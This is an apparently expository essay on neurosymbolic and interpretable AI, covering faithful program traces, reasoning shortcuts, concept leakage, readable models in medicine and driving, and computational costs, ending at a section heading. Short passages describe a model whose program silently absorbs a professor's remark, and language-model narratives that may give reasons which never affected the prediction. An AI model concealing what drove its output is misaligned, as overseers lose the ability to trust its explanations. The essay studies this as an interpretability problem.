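A language model can write a new program for each question. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) gave a language model a list of functions, such as one that finds named objects in an image, and had it write Python code that uses them. When asked how many muffins each child in a photograph can have for it to be fair, the model wrote a program that counts the muffins, counts the children and divides. The program found 8 muffins and 2 children and returned 4. If the detector had missed a muffin, the trace would have shown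 a count of 7 and an answer of 3, and a user could have spotted the mistake.

How much a trace explains depends on how much of the reasoning the program leaves to its functions, even though Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". Another of their programs finds a drink without alcohol by using one network to name each drink and then querying a language model about whether that drink contains alcohol. The trace records a "no" without a reason. A third program handles a question about the competition between two skyscrapers by identifying the buildings and passing the question to a language model, so the trace explains almost nothing about the answer.

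Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied the idea to questions written in words. A language model translates the question into a program, and an interpreter or solver runs it. If the question is whether a pear would sink in water, the model supplies the two densities and the solver compares them. Lyu and colleagues claim faithfulness only for the solving stage and call the translation "still opaque". The model also writes plain-English comments beside the code, but the solver ignores them, so a user who reads only the comments has no guarantee that they reflect how the answer was computed.

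A faithful trace can also be false. One program correctly answered "true" to a question about whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but relied on the claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. The example comes from a set of yes-or-no questions on which human judges rated only two-thirds of the programs with right answers as completely correct. Unlike a hidden error in a network, though, the false claim about Pakistan is visible in the program.

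*Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system, promises faithful reasoning as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. This confuses the faithfulness of the trace with the accuracy of the translation. If the model mistranslates the question, the trace still shows accurately how the solver got its answer, but the answer is to a different question. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that small translation errors can severely affect the result and that the translation can lose information the solver needs. Some systems therefore translate the question several times and take the most common answer. The trace of any one program then leaves out part of the reason for the final answer, which also depends on the other programs' outputs.

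Another problem is that reasoning models can solve a puzzle in prose before they write any code. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) checks for this in puzzles such as stacking blocks, and labels a program "hardcoded" if it prints an answer that it doesn't compute. A program that only prints "stop" has a perfectly faithful trace, but the trace omits the reasoning behind that answer, which happened outside the program.

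*Moxia* (2026), a system for mathematical problems, prevents this by restricting what the language model may write. For one counting problem, the model supplies only the numbers 7 and 3. Code that people can examine beforehand then computes the answer, and the explanation shows the steps of that code. Of 4,780 correct answers in a test, 4,770 came with such an explanation. In seven of the other ten cases, the system reported that no explanation was available rather than making one up.

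A solver's steps produce its conclusion, but they are hard to read. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) therefore builds a separate chain of if-then steps from the program that the solver has checked. Each step follows logically from the ones before, so a reader can verify the conclusion. But the solver may have reached that conclusion through different steps, so the chain is a post-hoc explanation, though more trustworthy than most.

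### Why the model wrote that program

Even a good trace doesn't explain why the language model wrote one program and not another. The muffin program treats "fair" as meaning an equal number each, and the trace shows that choice but not the reason for it. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), which adds a layer of logical reasoning to a language model, acknowledges this limit. It describes its explanations as faithful to the overall system and makes no claim about how the language model inside it reasons.

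The cue tests on stated reasoning suggest that a program's trace could omit something that influenced how the model wrote the program. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient's potassium level of 6.2 needs treatment, and mentions that a professor thinks it doesn't. Influenced by the remark, the model writes a program that recommends treatment only above 6.5. The trace correctly shows that 6.2 is below 6.5 and that the program therefore recommended no treatment, but it doesn't include the professor's remark.

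Not knowing why a language model wrote a particular program matters much less if people review the program before anyone uses it. Reviewers of flight software don't need to know why a human programmer wrote a certain line, because they can compare the line with its requirement. They can do the same with a language model's code if they have time and the code stays fixed afterwards. But if the model writes a new program for every patient or every junction, the choice of program is part of each decision, and that choice is as opaque as the network's other outputs.

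### A medical guideline as code

Medicine has many rules that developers can write down once and review. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) notes that guidelines from NICE, a British health institute, express clinical reasoning largely as "if-then" statements. It uses language models to turn the guidelines into logic programs.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a complete system of this kind. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft code for each guideline, and the researchers then checked it with structural audits, test cases and their own review. For each patient, a language model reads the clinical notes and fills in the values the guideline needs. If a value needs calculating, the model only copies out the raw evidence, and the code does the calculation. The code then follows the guideline's decision graph to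 an endpoint.

A simple rule might be to stop any drug that raises potassium if the patient's level is above 6. The trace for one patient could read:

1. Potassium: 6.2 (from this morning's blood test).
2. 6.2 is above 6.
3. Current drugs include spironolactone, which is on the list of drugs that raise potassium.
4. Recommendation: stop spironolactone.

A clinician can compare the first and third lines with the patient's record and the rest with the guideline. If the blood test actually showed 5.2, correcting the value and rerunning the code will remove the recommendation. If the patient has a heart condition that makes stopping the drug dangerous, a reviewer can see that the rule has no line for it. A professor's opinion in the notes can't change the threshold, although it might affect how the language model reads the notes.

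Two parts of the system remain neural. The language model extracts the values, and the trace doesn't show why it picked those values or what it missed. The language model also chooses between treatments when the guideline permits several, so the trace shows why each was allowed but not why the patient got the one chosen.

Other projects also use language models to write medical rules as code. *MedGuideX* (2026) uses a language model to turn guideline recommendations into decision trees, checks that every branch leads to an output, and compiles the trees into Python functions. It discards recommendations that don't fit a condition-action form, so the code can't represent everything in the guidelines. The project aims to build this logic into a language model. If that model answers without running the functions, its users must again rely on its stated reasoning. *Medical Heuristic Learning*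 (2026) has language models write and maintain clinical rules as code, using both statistical evidence and medical knowledge. People can read those rules, but a rule derived from patient data may still rest on a coincidence in the data.

Guidelines suit this approach because much of the information they use, such as blood results and lists of drugs, is already in the record in symbolic form. The approach would help much less with the chest X-ray classifier. A program could recommend a biopsy whenever the probability of a tumour is above some threshold, but its trace would begin with "tumour: 0.9" and would not show whether the network had based that number on the marker in the corner.

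## Whether the symbols mean what their names say

The program can't ensure that the meanings of the network's symbols match their names. If a car's trace begins with "pedestrian ahead: 0.9", most readers will assume that the network gives this symbol a high value when there is a pedestrian ahead and a low value when there isn't. But the program would run in exactly the same way if the number tracked red lights or wet roads. The developers choose the name before training begins, and if they train the network only on the car's final decisions, the symbol can take on any meaning that leads to correct decisions.

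### Confusing pedestrians with red lights

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is ahead. Its network might learn to report a red light in either case and never report a pedestrian. The car would still make the right decision in every scene, because both call for stopping, so a test of its driving would not reveal this error, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

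The confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the symbols with a different program. For example, an ambulance on an emergency call may pass red lights, so its emergency rule is to stop only if a pedestrian is ahead.

| What is there | What the network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule | Right action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |
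| Red light | Red light | Stop | Drive on | Drive on |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Drive on | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Drive on | Stop |

The ambulance would drive at pedestrians, although both rules are correct and it follows them exactly.

A car that keeps its ordinary rule has a milder problem. In their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) accept that a shortcut does no harm if people only want accurate outputs that obey the rule. But the car's explanations will be wrong. When it stops for a pedestrian, its trace will give a red light as the reason. The confusion also undermines formal verification. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when the pedestrian symbol is active, but the proof would be valid even if the network never activated that symbol.

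### Why right outputs don't settle the meaning

Let g be the true combination of symbols in a scene, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rule that turns a combination into an output. Training on outputs alone requires only that

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The intended assignment, α(g) = g, meets this condition. So does any other assignment that confuses only combinations with the same output. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under some simplifying assumptions, the number of possible shortcuts is the number of assignments that meet the condition, minus the intended one. (They assume, among other things, that each image has one true combination of symbols and each combination has one correct output.)

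The car example has four combinations. Only "neither" leads to "drive on", so the network has to label it correctly. It can label each of the other three as any of those three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, of which 26 are shortcuts. More images of the same four situations won't reduce the number of shortcuts, because all 27 assignments always give the right output.

Marconato and colleagues confirmed this with a task whose output is whether an odd number of three yes-or-no symbols are true. The training data included every combination of the symbols. For each of three neurosymbolic methods, they trained networks until 30 had nearly perfect outputs, and all 90 of these had learned a shortcut. When they made each symbol depend only on its own part of the input, no network learned a shortcut.

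Applying the same restriction to the car, so that the red-light symbol depends only on the traffic light and the pedestrian symbol only on people, would reduce its 27 assignments to one. But a camera image contains both, so software would first have to find and separate the objects, and it can make mistakes too.

This also explains why DeepProbLog's network could learn to read handwritten digits from their sums. It read each digit separately, and its training data gave the correct sum for every pair. When both images show the same digit d, the sum is 2d, which is different for every digit, so only one reading of each digit fits. Marra and colleagues describe a version without known sums, in which the network is given three images and the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can meet this requirement without learning anything about digits by calling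 every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

A network can also satisfy a rule of the form "if A, then B" by always making A false, without learning to recognise B. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) removed the labels from all the 6s in a set of handwritten digits and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. Five of the seven methods they tested recognised fewer than 8 per cent of the 6s. One of the five, semantic loss, never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9 and recognised no 6s.

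### Measurements on street scenes

BDD-OIA is a collection of real dashcam images that people have labelled with 21 yes-or-no symbols, such as "red light" and "road clear". A program uses the symbols to work out which of four actions are safe: going forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The actions are labelled too, so researchers can score the symbols and the actions separately. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) built a computer-generated counterpart, SDD-OIA, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, and also tested it with emergency rules for an ambulance. The table gives F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms. A perfect score is 100.

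| System | Images | Actions | Symbols | Actions under emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Real | 71.4 | 39.4 | Not tested |
| DeepProbLog, trained with symbol labels | Real | 68.2 | 60.5 | Not tested |
| DeepProbLog | Generated | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Generated | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck with some symbol labels | Generated | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary neural network | Generated | 93 | 44 | 47 |
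| CLIP, a pretrained image model | Generated | 90 | 43 | 81 |

(Logic Tensor Networks treat rules as matters of degree instead of calculating probabilities.)

Poor labels, as well as shortcuts, contributed to the low symbol scores. Even with symbol labels, DeepProbLog reached only 60.5 on the real images, partly because annotators had wrongly marked the symbols that permit a left turn as absent in many images. The rise from 39.4 without symbol labels to 60.5 with them is a better guide to how much training on actions alone lowered the score.

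The emergency results are also less clear than the ambulance example suggests. CLIP had the lowest symbol score but lost only 9 points, while the concept bottleneck had the highest and lost 15. However, the researchers had to extract symbols from CLIP and the ordinary network after training, using a method that adds noise, so those two symbol scores aren't fully comparable with the others. All five systems did worse under the new rules, and none had a symbol score above 61.

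The gap can be much wider on artificial tasks. In one digit-sum task, the training pairs contained either two even digits or two odd ones, so a model could misread the digits in many ways and still get the sums right. DeepProbLog scored 94 for the sums and 6 for the digits.

### Leakage through a concept's score

Even when a network is trained on symbol labels, a symbol's score can contain information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose a concept bottleneck model examines two knees with bone spurs, one with severe arthritis and the other with mild arthritis. The network might score "bone spur" at 0.95 for the first and 0.75 for the second. A radiologist would say both knees have bone spurs, but the part of the model that predicts severity from the scores can use the difference. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes this as leakage, in which the concept scores pass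 on information about the target that the concept labels don't contain.

Leaked information could come from anything in the image, including a marker in the corner. The case for faithful traces depends on the network passing on only the values of the named symbols. Leakage violates this condition even when the model has no direct connection from the image to the output.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. If C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ the network's score for it and Y the target, the concept leaks information about the task when

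I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept's score can also leak information about other concepts, for example if "bone spur" partly encodes how narrow the joint is.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as surplus accuracy. If the best possible predictor could get 80 per cent of cases right from the true concepts, and a model gets 88 per cent right from its own concept scores, the extra 8 points must come from other information in those scores. A surplus of zero does not rule out leakage, because a model that predicts some concepts badly can leak and still get no more than 80 per cent right.

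Another test shuffles the concepts. If a model's predictions depend on what its concepts mean, shuffling should reduce its accuracy to that of guessing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that its own design showed no sign of leakage in such tests. A "label-free" model, which uses a pretrained model such as CLIP instead of human labels to score the concepts, leaked strongly.

Developers can reduce leakage by rounding every score to yes or no before passing it to the second part of the model, but this also discards uncertainty, such as a 60 per cent chance that a light is red. Some newer designs instead represent each concept with a list of numbers, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these tend to leak more. In a comparison in *Measuring What Matters*, one such design leaked almost twice as much information about the task as the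 ordinary model. Another design leaked almost nothing, but only because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score isn't evidence that a model uses its concepts.

### Labels for the symbols

The most direct remedy for shortcuts is to label the symbols, as in the second row of the table. Labelling raised DeepProbLog's symbol score by about 21 points and lowered its action score by about 3. Labelling all 21 symbols in the 16,082 training images takes nearly 338,000 labels, and even that may not be enough. Twenty-one yes-or-no symbols have about two million combinations, and a flexible network can fit the combinations that appear in the labelled images while getting others wrong.

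Pretrained models could supply labels more cheaply, but they make mistakes even about basic concepts. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) trained a model that handles both images and text on the symbol labels of the generated street scenes. Its symbol accuracy rose from 0 to 37 per cent on test images, and to 32 per cent on images unlike those in training. (A starting point of exactly zero suggests strict scoring, perhaps with credit only when every symbol in an image is right.)

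Another approach needs only a few labelled examples of each concept, called prototypes, and the network classifies new images by their similarity to these. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) used a single labelled image per concept on two artificial tasks and found fewer shortcuts. It also reports better symbols on the real driving images. The method works best if the network represents images of the same thing similarly, which is more likely for a handwritten 3 than for "obstacle". According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, no remedy tested on BDD-OIA removed all the shortcuts.

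### Extra rules

Developers can also rule out wrong meanings by adding rules or tasks. For example, they could train the car's network on emergency driving as well as ordinary driving. A red light alone would then require stopping in ordinary driving but driving on in an emergency, so the network could no longer confuse it with a pedestrian. Only 4 of the 27 assignments would remain, the correct one and three shortcuts. Under all three shortcuts, the network identifies pedestrians correctly and can be wrong about the light only when a pedestrian is present, when the light doesn't affect the outcome of either rule.

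Takemura and Inoue tested this approach on digits, starting with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These settle the meaning of 0 and 1, but a network could label the last two sums as 3 + 2 and 3 + 3, or as 4 + 1 and 4 + 2. Their own method classified 41 per cent of the digits correctly, about what a network would get by recognising only the 0s and 1s. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 is logically enough to settle the rest, but accuracy rose only to 68 per cent. It reached 99.5 per cent when they also added 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4.

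DeepProbLog's digit accuracy stayed at 0.2 per cent throughout, which Takemura and Inoue attribute to shortcuts it couldn't escape. That explanation is doubtful, because a network that gets the sum 0 + 0 = 0 right must read both 0s correctly, so one that misreads nearly every digit isn't satisfying the rules. Another study of a similar task reports that DeepProbLog read about 43 per cent of the digits correctly, so the lower figure may result from how Takemura and Inoue set up or trained it.

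The choice of extra task matters. When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on both the sums and the products of a few pairs of digits, its symbol score was 99.8, compared with 0 for sums alone and 37.6 for products alone. Their overview shows that adding the task of identifying the larger of two digits would still leave some shortcuts. Extra tasks also need extra labels, and sometimes there is no sensible rule to add because the rules of the task, such as those of addition, are fixed.

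*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, swapping 1 and 2 may leave every condition satisfied. Software can look for these before anyone trains a network. Bortolotti and colleagues' tool counts the assignments that fit a set of rules and examples. For the task with three symbols and an odd-or-even output, it found 24 assignments with complete data and 192 with a single training example. It can't yet handle the real driving images because they don't meet its technical assumptions.

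### Uncertainty about the symbols

If developers can't remove the shortcuts, they can try to find out which symbols are unreliable. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several networks in turn. Each is trained to give the right outputs while predicting different symbols from the earlier networks, and the system averages their predictions. One network might label every pedestrian as a red light, and another might label every red light as a pedestrian. Their average is 0.5 for both symbols, so users can see that neither is reliable. The networks would still give the same predictions for green lights, because no shortcut affects that symbol.

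On the real driving images, DeepProbLog was highly overconfident about its symbols, with an average gap of 84 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The new method reduced this gap to 58 points overall, and from 75 to 14 for the symbols that matter for going forward or stopping. The method needs no symbol labels, but training time grows in proportion to the number of networks, and the researchers used 5 to 10.

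Expressing uncertainty about the symbols doesn't correct them. If an ambulance's model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a pedestrian being present, stopping is sensible, but the ambulance would also stop at every red light, even when its emergency rule allows it to go through.

### Human correction

People can use these uncertainty estimates to decide what to label. In an artificial task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues started with 10 labelled examples, then requested labels for the shapes whose symbols were most uncertain. Symbol accuracy was above 90 per cent after 50 requests, but levelled off at about 75 per cent when they chose shapes at random or by a single network's confidence. That is a large gain for little work, but street scenes are much harder to label than coloured shapes.

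People can also correct symbols while the system is in use, as a radiologist might correct "bone spur". There isn't time for this in a moving car. The person also has to notice the mistake, which is difficult when the model uses a shortcut, because the final output looks right. If the model leaks, a correction can make its output less accurate, because it replaces a score that carried hidden information with a plain yes or no. This fall in accuracy is evidence that the model had relied on something other than the concept.

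### The wrong rule

Even if the developers solve all these problems, and the pedestrian symbol is active exactly when there is a pedestrian ahead, the car can still follow a bad rule. Under the rule "Stop if a pedestrian is ahead", the car could stop on the tracks of a level crossing because someone has stepped into the road just beyond it. Its symbols would be correct, its trace would be faithful, and a proof that it obeys the rule would be valid. Marra and colleagues make the general point that a guarantee covers what people want only if the formal rule captures what they want.

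Explicit rules have an advantage here, because a reviewer can read this one, think of the level crossing and add an exception. Finding the same fault in a neural network would probably require testing it at a level crossing. But the reviewer has to think of the case, and each exception makes the program longer.

### Programs too long to follow

A program can be completely explicit and still be too long for anyone to understand. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer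 can check every step. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would take more than 20 years. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) used computer checks to confirm a later version with 76,000 lines. Reading that version at the same speed would take about five weeks, though reading a line is much easier than understanding its purpose.

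Lean's community certified the longer version as correct after several independent checks. Mathematicians can know that the theorem is true without reading this proof, as long as they trust the checking software and read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, which are far shorter. A machine can check each step of the proof, but a person can't follow it to understand why the conclusion holds.

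The same distinction would apply to a braking program whose trace had a million steps. A computer could confirm that each step followed from the last, and an authority could reasonably accept that as evidence that the program met its requirement. But an accident investigator could learn little from the trace about why the car had braked.

Checking by machine also depends on exact definitions. Lean has one for every term in the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has written one for "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. A proof about the braking program therefore has to assume that the network's symbol is correct, and no proof checker would detect that the network was reporting pedestrians as red lights.

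## What interpretable and symbolic systems achieve

Even if every symbol is named accurately, a readable system may be less accurate than a black box, cover fewer situations or take years of expert work to build. These disadvantages depend mostly on the input. They are often negligible when the data are named quantities, such as a patient's age and potassium level, but can be large when the data are pixels or free text.

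### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared features. She disputes the common assumption that a hospital or court must give up some accuracy to get a model that people can read.

One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Software that searches for the best short list of rules produced this alternative from Florida records:

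1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defence lawyer can apply it in seconds and object to it, for instance because it treats men and women differently.

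Rudin expects such results because many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be readable. A particular dataset may still not have a readable model that fits well, and finding the best short model can take a lot of computation. The argument is most convincing when the outcome is noisy. Whether someone is arrested depends on many things that no court record contains, so a more flexible model can't improve the predictions much. It may help much more with a chest X-ray, which may contain nearly all the evidence for a visible tumour.

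Readability can also expose errors that don't show up in accuracy scores. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a readable model to predict deaths from pneumonia, and it learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the data, because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers could see and remove the asthma term. The model was at least as accurate as the black boxes they compared it with.

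Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. She also makes a weaker proposal, that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. This would take developers little effort and would show in each case whether the interpretable models were less accurate.

### Images and free text

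Rudin's evidence is much thinner for images. The brightness of a single pixel means nothing alone, so no short list of rules over pixels will define a tumour. In the readable image models she describes, a neural network finds the patterns and only the last stage is readable. One of them identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs and adding up the similarity scores. It came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks. But the network also computes the similarity, and *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that image compression people barely notice can change which parts the model scores as similar. A user can therefore read the scores without knowing what the similarity is based on.

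Experiments with concept bottleneck models measure the loss of accuracy more directly. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues' models predicted the severity of arthritis as accurately as an ordinary network. On bird photographs, they named the wrong species 20 to 24 per cent of the time, depending on the training method, compared with about 17 per cent for the ordinary network. The difference makes sense because doctors grade arthritis by features such as bone spurs and joint space, so the ten concepts contain most of what determines the grade, while a list of 112 attributes leaves out more of what distinguishes one sparrow from another. DeepProbLog also did worse than an ordinary network on the generated street scenes, with an action score 13 points lower.

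For free text, no fully readable model comes near a large language model. Yang's explanation is theoretical. In a space with d dimensions, at most d directions can all be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. Language models appear to use these extra directions to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. If each concept needed a direction entirely to itself, the number of concepts would grow only linearly with d. This argument is about the capacity lost by making the whole model readable, and it doesn't measure lost accuracy. Making only a few stages readable, as Yang recommends, would leave most of the capacity intact.

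Yang also distinguishes knowledge of similarity, which suits neural networks, from knowledge of exact rules, which suits programs. Whether two words are near-synonyms is a matter of degree that no finite rule settles, whereas a line of code that almost follows its language's syntax is wrong. Medicine, driving and aviation all need both kinds of knowledge.

### Predicting deaths in intensive care

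Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, tried to predict which intensive-care patients with acute heart failure would die in hospital. They used 13,659 cases from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of American hospital records, and 2,103 of these cases ended in death. They started with four kinds of black-box model, including a neural network and a large collection of decision trees. Each model received 18 facts about a patient from the first 24 hours in intensive care, such as age, heart rate and urine output.

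The researchers then added information from SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy (pneumonia is a lung infection, which is a lung disease). Their software converted the codes for each hospital admission into 32 numbers and a set of category counts. This raised the models' AUC from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

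Part of the gain may come from information recorded after the first day. The 18 facts describe that day, but the codes cover the whole admission. If the codes include later diagnoses, the improved models had information that a doctor making a prediction on the first day would lack.

NEURON is described as neurosymbolic, but no program reasons over its symbols. The vocabulary supplies extra inputs to the same black boxes, and a reader cannot interpret the 32 numbers. A language model writes the explanations post hoc, as narratives, from the SHAP scores for the prediction, the patient's place in the medical hierarchy, the clinical notes and a collection of medical knowledge. The narratives scored 0.807 on what Chandrasekaran and colleagues call human-aligned metrics, against 0.558 for the SHAP output alone.

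That result measures how well the explanations suit people, not whether they are faithful. The narratives could be less faithful than the scores they replaced, because the language model reads the clinical notes and the predictor doesn't. If the notes mention a recent fall, the narrative may present it as a reason for the high risk even though it had no effect on the prediction.

All four of NEURON's baselines are hard to read, so the study didn't test whether a readable model would have done as well. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this on other intensive-care records in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*. Their software produces scorecards. A card might give two points for an age over 75 and three for very low blood pressure, then convert the total into a risk of death. The scorecards predicted deaths better than OASIS and SAPS II, two established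 hospital scores. They roughly matched both black-box models and APACHE IV, a more elaborate hospital score with at least three times as many parameters. Rudin co-wrote the paper, so this is not a neutral test of her view, but others can repeat it because the data are public.

A scorecard needs no separate test of faithfulness, because the points on the card are the calculation. But accuracy figures can't show whether doctors make better decisions with the scorecard.

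In medicine, explicit reasoning is competitive when the record already contains the relevant facts as numbers and codes, as it does for risk scores and many drug doses. It can't replace a network or a language model for reading scans and clinical notes.

### Rules against networks in driving

In 2023 a planner made mostly of rules won a major driving competition against learned systems. The nuPlan challenge used recordings of human driving in four cities. It gave each planner the positions of the surrounding road users, the map and the state of the traffic lights, so it tested planning but not perception. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) describe the winning entry in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. Its rule-based part works like this:

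1. It finds the centre line of the lane that leads along the route.
2. It assumes that other road users will keep their current speed and direction.
3. It makes 15 candidate paths from five target speeds and three positions, which are the centre line and one metre to either side of it. A standard formula slows the car behind slower traffic.
4. It simulates each candidate for four seconds and scores it for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.
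5. It follows the best candidate, or brakes hard if even that one would cause a collision within two seconds.

These rules scored about 93 out of 100 for driving in recorded traffic, while the learned planners in the same comparison scored between about 50 and 73. The competition also scored planners on how well they predicted the human driver's path, and the rules got only 42 for this. The team therefore added a small network that adjusted the path beyond the next two seconds, which doubled the prediction score and left the driving score unchanged. A network that the team trained purely to imitate human paths scored 86 for prediction but only 50 for driving.

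Learned planners have since caught up with the 2023 rules. In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared a newer network with those rules and tested a hybrid in which rules vary the network's path slightly, score the variations and choose one.

| Planner | Ordinary scenes, recorded traffic | Ordinary scenes, reacting traffic | Hard scenes, recorded traffic | Hard scenes, reacting traffic |
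|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from 2023 | 93 | 92 | 65 | 75 |
| Learned | 90 | 83 | 76 | 69 |
| Hybrid | 94 | 93 | 79 | 82 |

The hard scenes are biased against the rule-based planner, because Cheng, Chen and colleagues ran it on many scenes and kept those where it did worst. But the planner also has an advantage in all four columns, because it chooses a path by nearly the same measures that the benchmark uses to grade it. The hybrid's lead is harder to dismiss, since it was ahead on both sets. *CarPlanner* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also beat the 2023 rule-based planner, with a network that learned by trial and error. Like the hybrid, it used rules to help choose the final path.

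A hybrid planner can give a faithful but partial explanation of its path. Its log might show that the chosen path scored highest because the others passed too close to a truck. The log can't show why the network proposed those paths rather than a safer one.

The advantage of rules is smaller when a planner has to start from sensor data. In NAVSIM, a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, the rule-based planner scores 89 when given the true positions of everything around it, and human drivers score 95. *GoalFlow* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached 90 with a network that used camera images and laser scans. Each test covers only four seconds and the other vehicles don't react, so the scores are weak evidence about performance on long journeys.

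Rules are therefore competitive for planning in ordinary traffic when the car's surroundings are already known, but not for perception. They work best for choosing among paths that a network proposes. They do badly when the candidates don't include the right manoeuvre, such as moving well into the next lane to get round a broken-down lorry.

### The cost of computing an answer

The planner can check 15 candidates in very little time, but giving it more choices quickly increases the computation. If it could switch to any of its 15 options at the start of each second, there would be 15⁴, or 50,625, four-second plans.

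Reasoning about uncertain symbols has the same problem. Sixty yes-or-no symbols have about 10¹⁸ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 36 years. Often it can avoid checking them all. For example, to apply a rule about stopping for any of 60 independent hazards, it needs only the probability that all of them are absent. The calculation becomes difficult when rules combine the symbols in complicated ways. Marra and colleagues note that the exact calculation is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists don't expect to find a fast method that works for every case.

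One remedy is to convert the rules into a diagram in advance, as DeepProbLog does. Evaluating the diagram takes time proportional to its size, but the diagram can be exponentially large. Graphics processors speed up the evaluation but don't make the diagram smaller. Another remedy is to train a neural network to approximate the symbolic calculation. This is fast, but if the car or hospital uses the approximation, the symbolic program no longer produces the output, and its trace becomes a post-hoc explanation.

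Marra and colleagues reject the blanket claim that symbolic methods can't scale, noting that modern solvers handle some problems with millions of variables. This answers the objection well for a design office that can wait an hour for an unusually hard case. But a car or aircraft needs a result by a deadline every time, so engineers need a limit on the worst-case solving time. The designers of ACAS X avoided this problem by using precomputed tables.

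### The cost of writing and maintaining rules

Symbols and rules also take human work. The 338,000 labels for the real street scenes would take about 470 hours to make at five seconds each. Experts can write rules for a narrow subject, but Yang considers it intractable to build a symbolic system by hand that covers as much as a language model. He cites Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down general knowledge in logical form. He suggests merging the many symbolic systems that already exist, but doing so is still a research project.

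Language models now greatly reduce the work of writing rules, as in systems that turn medical guidelines into code, but they reduce the work of reviewing those rules less. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, and a reviewer may have to check each pair for conflicts. A guideline can also leave a condition vague, so that a clinician has to decide what the code should do.

Rule-based systems are often easier to maintain than neural networks. If a health authority changes a potassium threshold from 6 to 5.5, a programmer can change one number and retest the parts that depend on it. A network that learned the old threshold from patient records has to be retrained on new data and fully retested.

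### Symbolic AI under aviation rules

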